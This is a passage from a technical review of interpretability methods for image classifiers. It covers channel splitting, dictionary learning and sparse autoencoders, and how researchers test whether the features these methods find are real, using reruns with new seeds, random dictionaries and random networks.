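The shared input now appears twice, so adding the first two channels and subtracting the third restores 3p + 2q + t. For a clock image with (p, q, t) = (1, 0, 1), the new channels give 4, 1 and 1, so the total is 4 + 1 − 1 = 4, as before. The later layers receive the same numbers, so the network's output stays the same.

They applied the split to every channel in ResNet-50's penultimate layer that met the criterion. On new images of the two classes, the matching new channels reached 114% and 125% of the original activation on average, and the non-matching ones −9% and −21%. The residual stayed close to zero. Optimised images for the clock and cauliflower channels were also clearer after the split, although faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock image. These tests show that the method separates the two classes used to make the split,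 but a third concept that neither class contains could still be mixed into either new channel.

*Interpretability Without Tradeoffs* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not need classes. The method, first called ELUDe and later DUNE, collects the image positions where a unit is most active, however many kinds of image they come from. At each position, it multiplies each input by its weight to get that input's exact contribution. A clustering program then groups positions with similar patterns of contributions and determines the number of groups automatically.

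Each group becomes a subunit. If an input clearly matters more to some groups, the method assigns it only to those groups. It splits every other input equally among all the groups. In the example above, the two subunits would be 3p + 0.5t and 2q + 0.5t. Their sum is the original activation, so the method needs no residual channel.

Most of the tests used vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, but the current version also includes one convolutional network, ConvNeXt V2 Base. The table compares it with ViT-B/16, a transformer trained with class labels. Image similarity measures how alike a unit's 100 most activating images are in the network's own activations. Concept prediction is the correlation, times 100, between a unit's activation on new images and a prediction based on one named concept. The prediction uses an image-text model's estimate of how strongly that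 concept is present. The last column gives the highest score among the sparse autoencoders tested on each network.

| Network | Measure | Original units | Split units | Best sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Image similarity | 36.4 | 71.1 | 59.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | Concept prediction | 11.3 | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| ConvNeXt V2 Base | Image similarity | 9.9 | 32.7 | 30.4 |
| ConvNeXt V2 Base | Concept prediction | 18.2 | 18.5 | 33.0 |

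On the transformer, splitting improved both measures greatly. On the convolutional network, the most activating images became more alike, but a single concept predicted the units' activations hardly better than before. Three vision-language models also judged which units had the most coherent images. They ranked the split units first of 12 methods on the transformer and fourth of six on ConvNeXt V2, counting the original units as a method. The image-similarity score may favour splitting, because it compares images in the layer whose inputs the method used to form the groups.

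Preserving the output exactly is useful, but it doesn't show that the groups are right, because any division of the weights that adds up to the original does the same, including a random one. Bağcı and colleagues therefore tested random splits on DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. The random splits scored 35.7 on image similarity, about the same as the original units (36.2), while their method scored 64.9. The improvement must come from the grouping, not from having more units.

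The grouping still depends on the probe images. By default, a group needs at least 1,000 image positions, so a rare concept may not get its own subunit. The method also handles only linear layers and 1×1 convolutions, which do the channel mixing in ConvNeXt V2. Even if it handled depthwise convolutions, it could not divide their channels, because each has only one input channel.

Bağcı and colleagues tested whether the subunits can be changed separately in a vision-language model. They switched off the subunits that contributed to the model's answer that an object was present, then checked its captions. At the setting that gave the best balance for their method, the object disappeared from 69% of captions, compared with 19% when they switched off whole units chosen in the same way. The captions also lost 44% of the other objects, compared with 22% with whole units. Switching off subunits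 gave more control over the chosen object, but it still affected many others.

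## Dictionary learning on the activations of image classifiers

Dictionary learning looks for a new set of directions in a layer's activation space and describes each activation vector as a weighted sum of them, usually with only a few active at a time. Splitting a channel's incoming weights, by contrast, still starts from the channel. The dictionary learning calculation needs no class labels, though researchers often use labels to choose the images or judge the results.

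### The common sum and its constraints

Most of these methods approximate the activation vector x at an image position by

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

The notation follows Gorton (2024), *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. The directions d_i make up the dictionary and are the same for every image. The coefficient f_i(x) measures how strongly direction i is present in x, and b is a constant offset.

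In the earlier two-channel layer, fur produced the activations (2, 1) and wheels produced (1, 2). Suppose grass produces (1, 1), and each pair is multiplied by how strongly the thing is present. A value of 3 in the first channel could then come from fur at strength 1.5, wheels at strength 3 or grass at strength 3. A dictionary with the directions (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1) needs only one nonzero coefficient to describe each case. For example, grass at strength 3 gives the activations (3, 3) and the coefficients (0, 0, 3).

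However, fur and wheels at the same position, each at strength 1, also give (3, 3), so this case can't be distinguished from grass using the activations alone. A sparse method returns grass because grass needs only one direction. This is the right choice only if fur and wheels rarely occur together.

No weighted sum of the two channels can detect grass alone either. Since (1, 1) is a third of (2, 1) + (1, 2), any sum that gives 0 for fur and for wheels also gives 0 for grass. The coefficients must therefore be calculated nonlinearly, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests that this may be essential for extracting concepts well.

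In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) treat several concept extraction methods as versions of one problem. Each method approximates every activation by a sum of directions scaled by coefficients, and minimises the squared error over all activations. The methods differ in the limits they put on the coefficients and directions.

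| Method | Coefficients | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | One is 1, the rest are 0 | Averages of clusters |
| Principal component analysis | Any sign | Perpendicular |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | Zero or positive | No negative entries |
| Sparse autoencoder | Calculated by a network, few nonzero | No fixed limit |

K-means replaces each activation vector with the average of its cluster, so a position that shows both fur and grass must be assigned to one or the other. Principal component analysis gives the smallest error for a given number of directions, but it allows at most two directions in a two-channel layer. It can also produce negative activations that the layer never outputs. Non-negative matrix factorization can only add directions, so the directions it finds tend to correspond to parts of objects.

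On ResNet-50, Fel and colleagues measured a relative reconstruction error of 0.54 for principal component analysis, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for K-means. The share of zero coefficients was 0%, 44% and 95% respectively. NMF was almost as accurate as principal component analysis, and its coefficients were much sparser.

A sparse autoencoder trains a small network to calculate the coefficients. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, uses

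z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = MSE(x̂, x) + λ · mean|z|

The entries of z are the coefficients f_i, and the columns of W_dec are the directions d_i. MSE is the mean squared error of the reconstruction x̂. The second term penalises large coefficients and pushes many of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

Halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty in this loss without changing the reconstruction. Gorton prevents this by multiplying each coefficient by the length of its direction. For the activations (3, 3), the penalty is then 3 × √2 ≈ 4.24 for grass and 2 × √5 ≈ 4.47 for fur plus wheels, so grass has the lower penalty. Without the multiplication, the penalties would be 3 and 2, and fur plus wheels would have the lower penalty only because the grass direction is shorter.

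Some constraint is necessary because the activations alone may not determine the directions. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat concepts as hidden variables that generate the activations. In one of their examples, the concepts c are independent variables with bell-curve distributions, and x = Gc. The distribution of x then depends only on GGᵀ. If R is any rotation, replacing G with GR changes the directions but not the distribution, because

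(GR)(GR)ᵀ = GRRᵀGᵀ = GGᵀ

Images alone cannot determine which set of directions is right, no matter how many are used. Requiring sparse or non-negative coefficients rules out many alternatives, but both requirements are assumptions about how the network represents things. Squires and Ravikumar note that even with these assumptions, sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds can produce very different dictionaries.

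### From single classes to whole layers

Earlier methods often built a separate dictionary for each class. In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) ran K-means on a VGG-16's activations separately for each of six kinds of vehicle, using photographs cropped around the vehicle. They first scaled each activation vector to length 1, which removed differences in overall strength. They judged by eye that about 70% of the clusters contained similar image patches, compared with about 30% of single channels.

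They also tested the clusters as detectors for annotated points on the vehicles. For cars, the best cluster for each point had a mean average precision of 0.45, compared with 0.38 for the best single channel and 0.58 for a classifier trained on the annotations. Each dictionary started with as many clusters as the layer had channels and then merged some, so the clusters' higher precision than single channels was not due to greater numbers. But the clusters had the advantage of specialising in one kind of vehicle, whereas the channels serve all of ImageNet's classes. Labels had therefore influenced the dictionary before clustering began. Some clusters also captured the usual surroundings of a class, such as sky around aeroplanes and railway tracks around trains.

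In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) learn one set of directions for a whole layer without selecting images by class. Each direction w_i has a threshold b_i, and counts as present at a position if w_i · x exceeds b_i, where x is the activation vector at that position. The method rotates the activation space until only a few directions count as present at each position. They reason that a patch of a red car may be "car" and "red", but should not also be "plane", "sky" and "white".

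Random rotations had reduced the number of matches in Network Dissection, but the rotations that Doumanoglou and colleagues learned scored better than the channels. They learned the rotations without annotations and used annotations only to score them. The learned directions are perpendicular, so they cannot outnumber the channels, and the method could not give fur, wheels and grass separate directions in the two-channel layer.

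Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023), in *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, cluster the channels themselves. They divide each image into patches, run each patch through the network separately and record which patch produces the largest response in each channel. Channels that repeatedly peak at similar places form a group. They use a class-aware measure later, when they visualise the groups. Each channel belongs to only one group, so the method can combine related channels but cannot split a polysemantic one.

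### Grouping images, neurons and pixels together

Saini and Papalexakis (2020), in *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied NMF to the activations of several layers and to the images' pixels at the same time. Their network was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes, which its creators grouped into 20 superclasses such as trees and flowers. The method minimises

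Σ_i ‖D_i − P_i F‖² + Σ_j ‖A_j − O_j F‖²

with no negative entries in P_i, O_j or F, and with extra terms that limit their size. Each column of D_i contains one image's pixel values for colour i. The same column of A_j contains that image's activations in layer j, flattened into a single list. A "neuron" here is therefore one channel at one position, and the method describes whole images instead of patches.

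The matrices share F, which describes each image with 20 coefficients, one per factor. P_i gives the pixel pattern of each factor, and O_j gives its neuron pattern. If an image has a high coefficient only for factor 3, the method must reconstruct its pixels and its activations in every layer from factor 3's patterns.

Many factors collected similar images. One contained mostly bees, beetles and spiders, and another mostly willows, maples, pines and oaks. Saini and Papalexakis afterwards used class labels to list the top classes in each factor and name the factor after its strongest superclass. Some factors were more mixed than their names suggest. The top classes in "household electrical devices" were telephones, cockroaches and cups, and those in "large omnivores and herbivores" included lawn mowers. The dictionary had 20 factors, the same as the number of superclasses, so the labels may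 have influenced its size.

To compare layers, they calculated the cosine similarity between the neuron patterns of every pair of factors. The patterns overlapped less in deeper layers, in both the ResNet-18 and a VGG-11. This is expected, because a classifier has to separate its classes by its last layer.

The pixel patterns are less informative about the network. For the factor with mountains, castles and bridges, the pattern is blue at the top, green in the middle and red towards the bottom. Much of this could come from averaging outdoor photographs, whatever the network does with them. Because the calculation includes the pixels, they can also affect which images share a factor.

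A second experiment avoided this problem by leaving out the pixels. Saini and Papalexakis trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include no people, trees or crockery, and analysed its responses to CIFAR-100. One factor still grouped women, men, boys, girls and babies, and another grouped several kinds of tree. A factor with plates, bowls, cans and clocks may reflect round shapes more than any category. The network evidently preserved similarities that were not in its training labels, although an untrained network might preserve some of them too. As a further check, they measured how sensitive the class scores were to each factor, so this part of the analysis did use the network's classes.

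### Simple and complex features in ResNet-50

*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) built a much larger dictionary. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and took activations from its last convolutional layer, which has 2,048 channels and 49 positions. The 1.2 million training images gave about 58 million activation vectors. They used NMF to learn 10,000 directions from these vectors, almost five per channel. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions left more than 99% of the network's predictions unchanged.

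The NMF formula contains no labels, but the dictionary was designed around ImageNet's classes, with ten features for each of the 1,000. For a new image, the method finds the non-negative coefficients with the smallest reconstruction error. When there are more directions than channels, several sets of coefficients can give the same smallest error, as with (3, 3) in the two-channel example, and this step has no sparsity penalty for choosing between them.

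The 2024 study also measured whether each direction relies on one channel or many. It scored the sparsity of each direction's weights with the measure that Wehrheim and colleagues used for changes in dog parts. Some directions scored near 1, meaning they almost coincide with a single channel, while others were spread over many. Single channels are therefore a reasonable unit for only some of this network's features.

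To measure a feature's complexity, Fel and colleagues tested how early in the network a linear prediction could recover its value z. The score is

K = 1 − (1/n) Σ_ℓ Var(z) R²_ℓ

where n is the number of layers tested and R²_ℓ is the share of z's variation that the best linear prediction from layer ℓ explains. Suppose z has variance 1 and there are four layers. If R² is 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, then K is 0.075, and the feature is simple. If R² is 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, then K is 0.55, because the feature becomes available only late.

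Simple features included sky, grass, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. Features related to people were in between, although ImageNet has no general class for humans.

ResNet-50 has residual connections, which add a block's input to its output and so let information skip the block's calculations. Fel and colleagues compared the 100 simplest and 100 most complex features. For the simple features, the residual path carried nearly all the information after about the third block. The complex features developed gradually through both the residual path and the blocks' calculations. A repeat with another ResNet-50, a different dictionary and a different measure showed the same general trend.

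Complex features also tended to appear later in training. The score for how late a feature appears has the same form as K, but averages over training epochs instead of layers. Its correlation with K was close to 0.5.

To find out which features the network relies on, the study calculated how much each one contributes to the class scores. Only a linear step separates this layer from the scores, so the contribution of feature i to a class is z_i multiplied by d_i · W, where W contains the weights for that class. A feature's importance is its average absolute contribution. Important features were not especially simple after the first epoch, but by the end of training the simpler features were generally more important. This calculation depends on class labels again, after the dictionary was complete, because training had fitted W to them.

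Differences in variance could explain part of these relationships. A feature with variance 0.5 that every layer predicts perfectly has K = 0.5, which makes it look fairly complex. The score for training time also includes the variance, so the two scores would correlate somewhat even if depth and training time were unrelated. If the directions have similar lengths, a feature that varies little will also tend to contribute little to the class scores. Fel and colleagues say the variance is typically around 1 or less. Using R² without the variance would remove this concern.

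They also report that the most important 1% of features became simpler during training, and compare this to sedimentation, with important features settling into earlier layers. But they extracted a new dictionary at each epoch, so the top 1% may not contain the same features throughout. Features that were already simple may have become more important.

Fel and colleagues call complex features "support features" because they matter little individually but a good deal together. Removing them progressively, starting with the most complex, noticeably reduced the network's performance. All the main results come from one architecture and one training schedule, and they list both as limitations.

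### Curve detectors missing from the channels

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Earlier researchers had examined the network's channels in detail and found a family of curve detectors, each responding to curves at a particular orientation. Some orientations had no dedicated channel.

For the autoencoders, Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet training image, favouring positions with large activations because most positions show mostly background. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many directions as the layers had channels. To interpret a direction, Gorton looked at generated images and at images from ten levels of activation, from zero to the maximum. This avoids judging a direction only by its strongest examples. Gorton did not use class labels in the analysis after the dictionaries were learned.

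For curves, Gorton also used synthetic drawings with controlled orientations and radii. Some directions closely matched the known curve channels, while others responded to orientations between those the channels prefer. A combination of channels can represent such an orientation even if no single channel prefers it. Suppose one channel prefers curves at 0 degrees and another at 40 degrees, and both respond moderately at 20 degrees. The activations (1, 1) then indicate a curve at 20 degrees, just as they indicated grass in the earlier example.

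It is less clear how many detectors were "missing", because the number of new directions may depend on the size of the dictionary. Orientation varies continuously, so a larger dictionary might add directions at 10 and 30 degrees. The new directions describe real patterns in the activations, but Gorton did not test whether later layers use them. Evidence that they do would be a better reason to treat each direction as a separate feature of the network.

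The autoencoders also split some channels that respond to several things. Channel 359 in layer mixed3b responds to curves at two very different orientations. It contributed mainly to three directions, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the mixed direction was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the mixed direction fell and those of the other two rose.

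This supports the suspicion that the mixed direction is an artefact, but a stronger penalty favours the sparser description whether or not the network uses it. Another channel that earlier researchers could not classify split into directions for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters, which detect edges or stripes regardless of their exact position. Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples instead of a systematic count, so the report does not show how often such splits succeed.

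### Branches in the same network

InceptionV1's later layers apply kernels of several sizes in parallel branches and then join the resulting channels. In mixed3a and mixed3b, Gorton first trained autoencoders on a single branch, expecting each feature to stay within the branch whose kernel size suited it best. A later autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b showed that many directions were instead spread across branches. The most concentrated directions, which included curve detectors, had about 80% of their positive weight on the 5×5 branch. The curve results remain valid, but an autoencoder trained on one branch will miss features that depend on several.

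*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the analysis to the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, and included all branches from the start. Its autoencoders keep the 32 largest coefficients at each position and set the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. Each dictionary has 16 times as many directions as its layer has channels.

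Bozoukov found that the 5×5 branches had many directions for animals. Those in mixed4b often responded to animals facing a particular way or on one side of the image, and those in mixed4d and mixed4e to particular species. In mixed4a, however, the 5×5 branch seemed to specialise in complex geometric shapes. Colour directions in mixed4d relied heavily on the 1×1 branch, which suits them because detecting colour doesn't require comparing neighbouring positions.

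The strength of this specialisation is harder to judge. Bozoukov describes one animal direction in mixed4c as specialised because about 40% of its norm lies in the 5×5 branch, which contains 64 of the layer's 512 channels. A random direction would have about 12.5% of its squared length in that branch, but about 35% of its length, since √0.125 ≈ 0.35. The 40% therefore indicates strong specialisation only if it refers to squared length or a similar measure.

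Bozoukov also traced a small circuit from directions for animals facing left and right in mixed4b, to a direction for animal faces in mixed4c, and then to directions for dog fur and legs in mixed4d. To find these links, Bozoukov removed the activation vector most closely related to a direction and looked for the vector in the next layer that changed most. This is stronger evidence than similar-looking examples alone, but it covers only one circuit. Training only on the ten largest activation vectors in each image may have made objects such as animals more prominent in the dictionary than backgrounds.

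Bozoukov did not use class labels after learning the dictionaries. The descriptions come from looking at images, and terms such as "species-specific" were not checked against annotations.

### Ablations in an aircraft classifier

Sharma tested whether such features affect a classifier's output. Sharma fine-tuned a ConvNeXt-Tiny to recognise 70 aircraft families, reaching 92.2% test accuracy. The network's final convolutional stage has 768 channels and a 7×7 grid of positions. Sharma learned 8,192 directions from this stage's activations, and their sums explained 99.78% of the variance on test images.

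The autoencoder's loss did not use class labels, but Sharma used them afterwards to measure how strongly each direction favoured one aircraft family, and later to score the ablations. For three of the eight directions chosen for testing, the 50 most activating patches all came from one family, so it is hard to tell whether such a direction represents an aircraft part or the family itself.

Most of the eight directions had one dominant theme with some exceptions. One responded mainly to the housings under the wings that cover the flap mechanism, but also to other parts of the fuselage. Another responded mainly to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737 and sometimes to the area around its engines. Sharma describes them as partly interpretable but still polysemantic.

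The first ablation blurred the patch where a direction was most active, or the 3×3 block of patches around it. The second set the direction's coefficient to zero inside the network, at its strongest position or everywhere. The table gives averages over the eight directions, and its middle column shows how far the raw score for the correct class fell.

| Change | Fall in correct-class score | Predictions changed |
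|---|---|---|
| Blur the strongest patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur the 3×3 block around the strongest patch | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3×3 block | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Remove the direction at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Remove the direction everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Remove a random direction everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |

Blurring the selected areas lowered the score much more than blurring random ones. However, blurring removes everything visible in an area, including what other directions respond to. Removing the direction itself lowered the score only about 2% as much as blurring the larger block did. The eight directions are therefore good at locating important parts of the image, but none has much influence on the prediction by itself.

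The random controls are also fairly weak. A random patch may show sky or runway, while the selected patches usually show the aircraft. Most directions in a sparse dictionary should be inactive in any given image, so removing a random one will often change nothing. A stricter control would remove another direction that is active in the same image.

Localisation is coarse because each position covers one forty-ninth of the image, and its activations also depend on the surrounding area. Ablating a direction at every position had about 14 times the effect of ablating it only at its strongest one, which suggests that directions are also spread across the image. ConvNeXt averages all 49 positions before classifying, so most of a direction's total activation probably lies outside the patch that an analyst would use to name it.

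Sharma suggests that future work remove groups of related directions, since removing one at a time can underestimate the effect of a feature that several directions share. The eight directions were chosen by hand for being interpretable and varied, so they may not represent the other 8,184.

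## Testing dictionaries with new seeds, random networks and annotations

Many different dictionaries reconstruct a layer's activations about equally well, so a dictionary can reconstruct them almost perfectly and still contain directions that the network does not use. To test whether the network uses a dictionary's features (its directions and their coefficients), researchers learn the dictionary again, compare it with random ones, score it against annotations, or change a feature and observe the effect. Most of these tests have used transformers and language models, so it is less clear how far the results apply to convolutional networks.

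### What unlabelled data cannot settle

In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved that unsupervised learning cannot identify the independent factors behind a set of data without further assumptions. Two factors with Gaussian distributions are enough to show the problem. Suppose the images in a collection differ only in the size s and the brightness b of one object. These vary independently, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

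u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2

Both u and v are Gaussian with variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For Gaussian variables like these, zero covariance means independence, so u and v are independent factors too. A program that draws s and b at random produces the same distribution of images as one that draws u and v and converts them into s and b. No number of images can therefore show that the real factors are size and brightness rather than u and v, which each mix the two.

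The rotation example from Squires and Ravikumar uses the same argument for any number of Gaussian concepts. The theorem also covers independent factors with other continuous distributions. One can rescale each factor until it is Gaussian, rotate the result and undo the rescaling. This gives new factors with the same distribution as the old ones, but each new factor mixes all the old ones.

That rescaling is nonlinear, whereas a dictionary only adds up its directions. Under this restriction, non-Gaussian data can contain evidence about the right directions, such as sparsity. Suppose s and b are now each nonzero in a random 10% of images. Together they have an average of 0.2 nonzero values per image. Both u and v are nonzero whenever s or b is, which happens in 19% of images, so they average 0.38. A method that minimizes the number of nonzero values will choose s and b, which is correct only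 if the network's own features are sparse.

The features must also sometimes appear separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always appear together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without additional assumptions. For example, if whiskers and pointed ears always appear together and equally strongly, the activations contain only the sum of their two directions.

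In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders find the right directions when the assumption of sparsity is true. They generated artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and target number of active coefficients. When all directions were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. One of them matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each input, found 99.9% of the directions, so the data contained enough information to find them.

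In a more realistic version, some directions were much rarer than others. TopK found 43% of the directions and the other three types found 7–9%, almost all among the most common. All four still explained about 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the right directions, even when the dictionary's assumptions hold.

### Reruns with new seeds

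Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much a dictionary depends on its random starting weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on language model activations, using the same data in the same order and changing only those weights.

A dictionary's features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair the features from two runs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Each feature has a direction and a set of encoder weights that determine its coefficient, and Paulo and Belrose paired the features once by direction and once by encoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

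Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no counterpart in any other run. Overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with longer training. TopK autoencoders were less stable than autoencoders with an ordinary sparsity penalty, although TopK did best in the artificial test.

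A feature that appears in only one run can still be easy to interpret. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given its description predicted well where it was active (a score of 0.865 out of 1), but the most similar feature in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of about 0.10. The network may contain many more interpretable patterns than one dictionary can list, with each run finding a different selection. A feature that doesn't recur therefore isn't necessarily an artefact, but the list of features does depend on the run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

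Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found a similar problem in vision models. They measured the stability of two dictionaries with n directions each as

stability = max_π (1/n) Σ_i d_i · d′_π(i)

where the directions have length 1 and π is a one-to-one pairing. For TopK autoencoders trained on DINOv2, a vision transformer, the stability between runs was about 0.5. Fel and colleagues interpret this, as a first approximation, to mean that half of the features recur and the other half are new. The same average would result if every feature had a partner with a similarity of 0.5, in which case none would recur closely. Paulo and Belrose found separate groups of similar and dissimilar pairs in language models, which supports the first interpretation.

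To make dictionaries more stable, Fel and colleagues required every direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with no negative weights. If a layer's only activations were (2, 1) for fur and (1, 2) for wheels, a dictionary could contain either vector or a point between them, such as (1.5, 1.5), but not (2, 0). They report that this makes sparse autoencoders about as stable as older dictionary methods. A relaxed version lets directions differ slightly from these averages and reconstructs activations about as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders.

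Stability obtained in this way is not evidence that the directions are right, because a program that always returned the same arbitrary directions would also be perfectly stable. The restriction can also exclude a correct direction. If whiskers never appear without fur, no average of real activations represents whiskers alone. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) also cites Brzozowski and Chung, who traced the stability of archetypal autoencoders to their initialisation and to the stability measure itself. Li also cites Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that groups of directions can span the same subspace in different runs even when the individual directions differ.

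### Removing the same feature in two dictionaries

Two features can have the same direction but be active in different parts of an image, so similar directions do not guarantee similar effects. Li therefore compared the effects of removing them. In this test, δ is the change in a transformer's output after removing a feature from one dictionary, and δ′ is the change after removing its partner from another. The error for the pair is

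ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

with both sums taken over the same images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. For example, if the second removal changes the output in the same direction but only half as much, ε is exactly 0.25.

Li trained five dictionaries in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each dictionary and paired every sampled feature with its match in each of the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. SigLIP is a vision transformer like DINOv2, but it is trained on images paired with text.

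| Network and layer | Features per dictionary | Pairs that passed | Sampled features that passed in all four other dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 11.9% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41.3% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 69.9% | 368 of 640 |

Li had developed the test on DINOv2's layer 11 with 6,144 features, where 40.5% of pairs passed. Halving the dictionary raised the pass rate by almost 30 points, which agrees with the finding that smaller dictionaries are more stable. The rates might also be higher with more training images, since each dictionary was trained on only 4,000.

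At the layer where Li removes the features, the corresponding error is 1 + r² − 2rcρ, where c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the two features' coefficients across image positions, and r is the relative size of the coefficients. If the directions are identical and the coefficients are equally large, c and r are both 1. If the features are also active in somewhat different places, so that ρ is 0.8, the error is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, which is too high to pass. This calculation takes less compute, and its prediction was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

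The failures may occur because a second run splits a feature among several others. Li tested this by approximating each feature with a weighted sum of all the features in the second dictionary. In each setting, at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 pairs with dissimilar partners passed. Splitting that a fixed weighted sum could reverse therefore explains few of the failures.

### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues also trained partly random dictionaries on language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B. In one version, they fixed the directions at random values and learned only how to calculate the coefficients. In another, they fixed the encoder weights and learned the directions and the thresholds for activity. In a third, near-random version, each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

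They compared these dictionaries with fully trained ones on four measures. The first is the share of variance explained. To measure interpretability, one language model describes a feature from text that activates it, and another uses the description to predict whether new passages activate it. Concept prediction measures how well the single best feature predicts a labelled concept, such as the sentiment of a review. The editing test measures whether transferring coefficients from "Tokyo" to "Paris" makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris.

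| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Concept prediction | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Partly random dictionaries can differ greatly in how much they learn. A near-random direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction perpendicular to the starting one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the near-random dictionaries could still learn a lot. With completely fixed directions, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62.

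The results show that the usual scores hardly distinguish a thoroughly trained dictionary from a heavily restricted one, but they don't show that trained dictionaries are random. Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders in general. The editing result also matters for the intervention test of an intrinsic feature. The edit uses a learned mask to select which coefficients to transfer, so it can combine many features, and its success is weak evidence that any one of them is a feature of the network.

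Li's random control gave a much clearer result. None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second dictionary had random directions. But this is a weak control. At the edited layer, the lowest possible error for given c and ρ is 1 − (cρ)², so a pair needs a direction similarity of at least 0.87 to pass there, and random directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never come that close to a learned one.

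In another, more informative control, Li trained dictionaries on artificial Gaussian activations with the same covariance as the real ones, in two of the three settings. Only one of 5,120 pairs passed. If covariance were enough to determine the learned features, many more should have passed. The features that recur between ordinary runs must therefore depend on something beyond covariance. This is consistent with the theoretical argument, by which a method can't choose between rotations using covariance alone.

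### Random networks and random layers

To test whether a network's training produced the features, researchers have to randomise the network, not just the dictionary. Heap and colleagues, cited by Korznikov and colleagues, did this with transformers in 2025 and concluded that sparse autoencoders can also be used to find readable features in randomly initialised transformers. Readable features alone therefore do not show that a network learned them. Some of the structure may come from the inputs, which even random weights partly preserve.

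Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, compared trained and random convolutional layers by measuring how much of a layer's input can be reconstructed from its output, although they did not use dictionaries. They took patches of the input to each convolutional layer, applied the layer's kernels, normalisation and nonlinear function, and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patches from the result. They repeated this with random kernels on the same patches. The score is R², the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers.

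Spiridonov and colleagues tested nine ImageNet networks and four networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The average difference between trained and random layers ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Trained layers preserved less of their input in 10 of the 13 networks, though in three of those the difference was smaller than 0.01, which they consider too small to interpret. The number of directions the input varies in, relative to the number of output channels, has a much larger effect than training on how much of a layer's input can be recovered.

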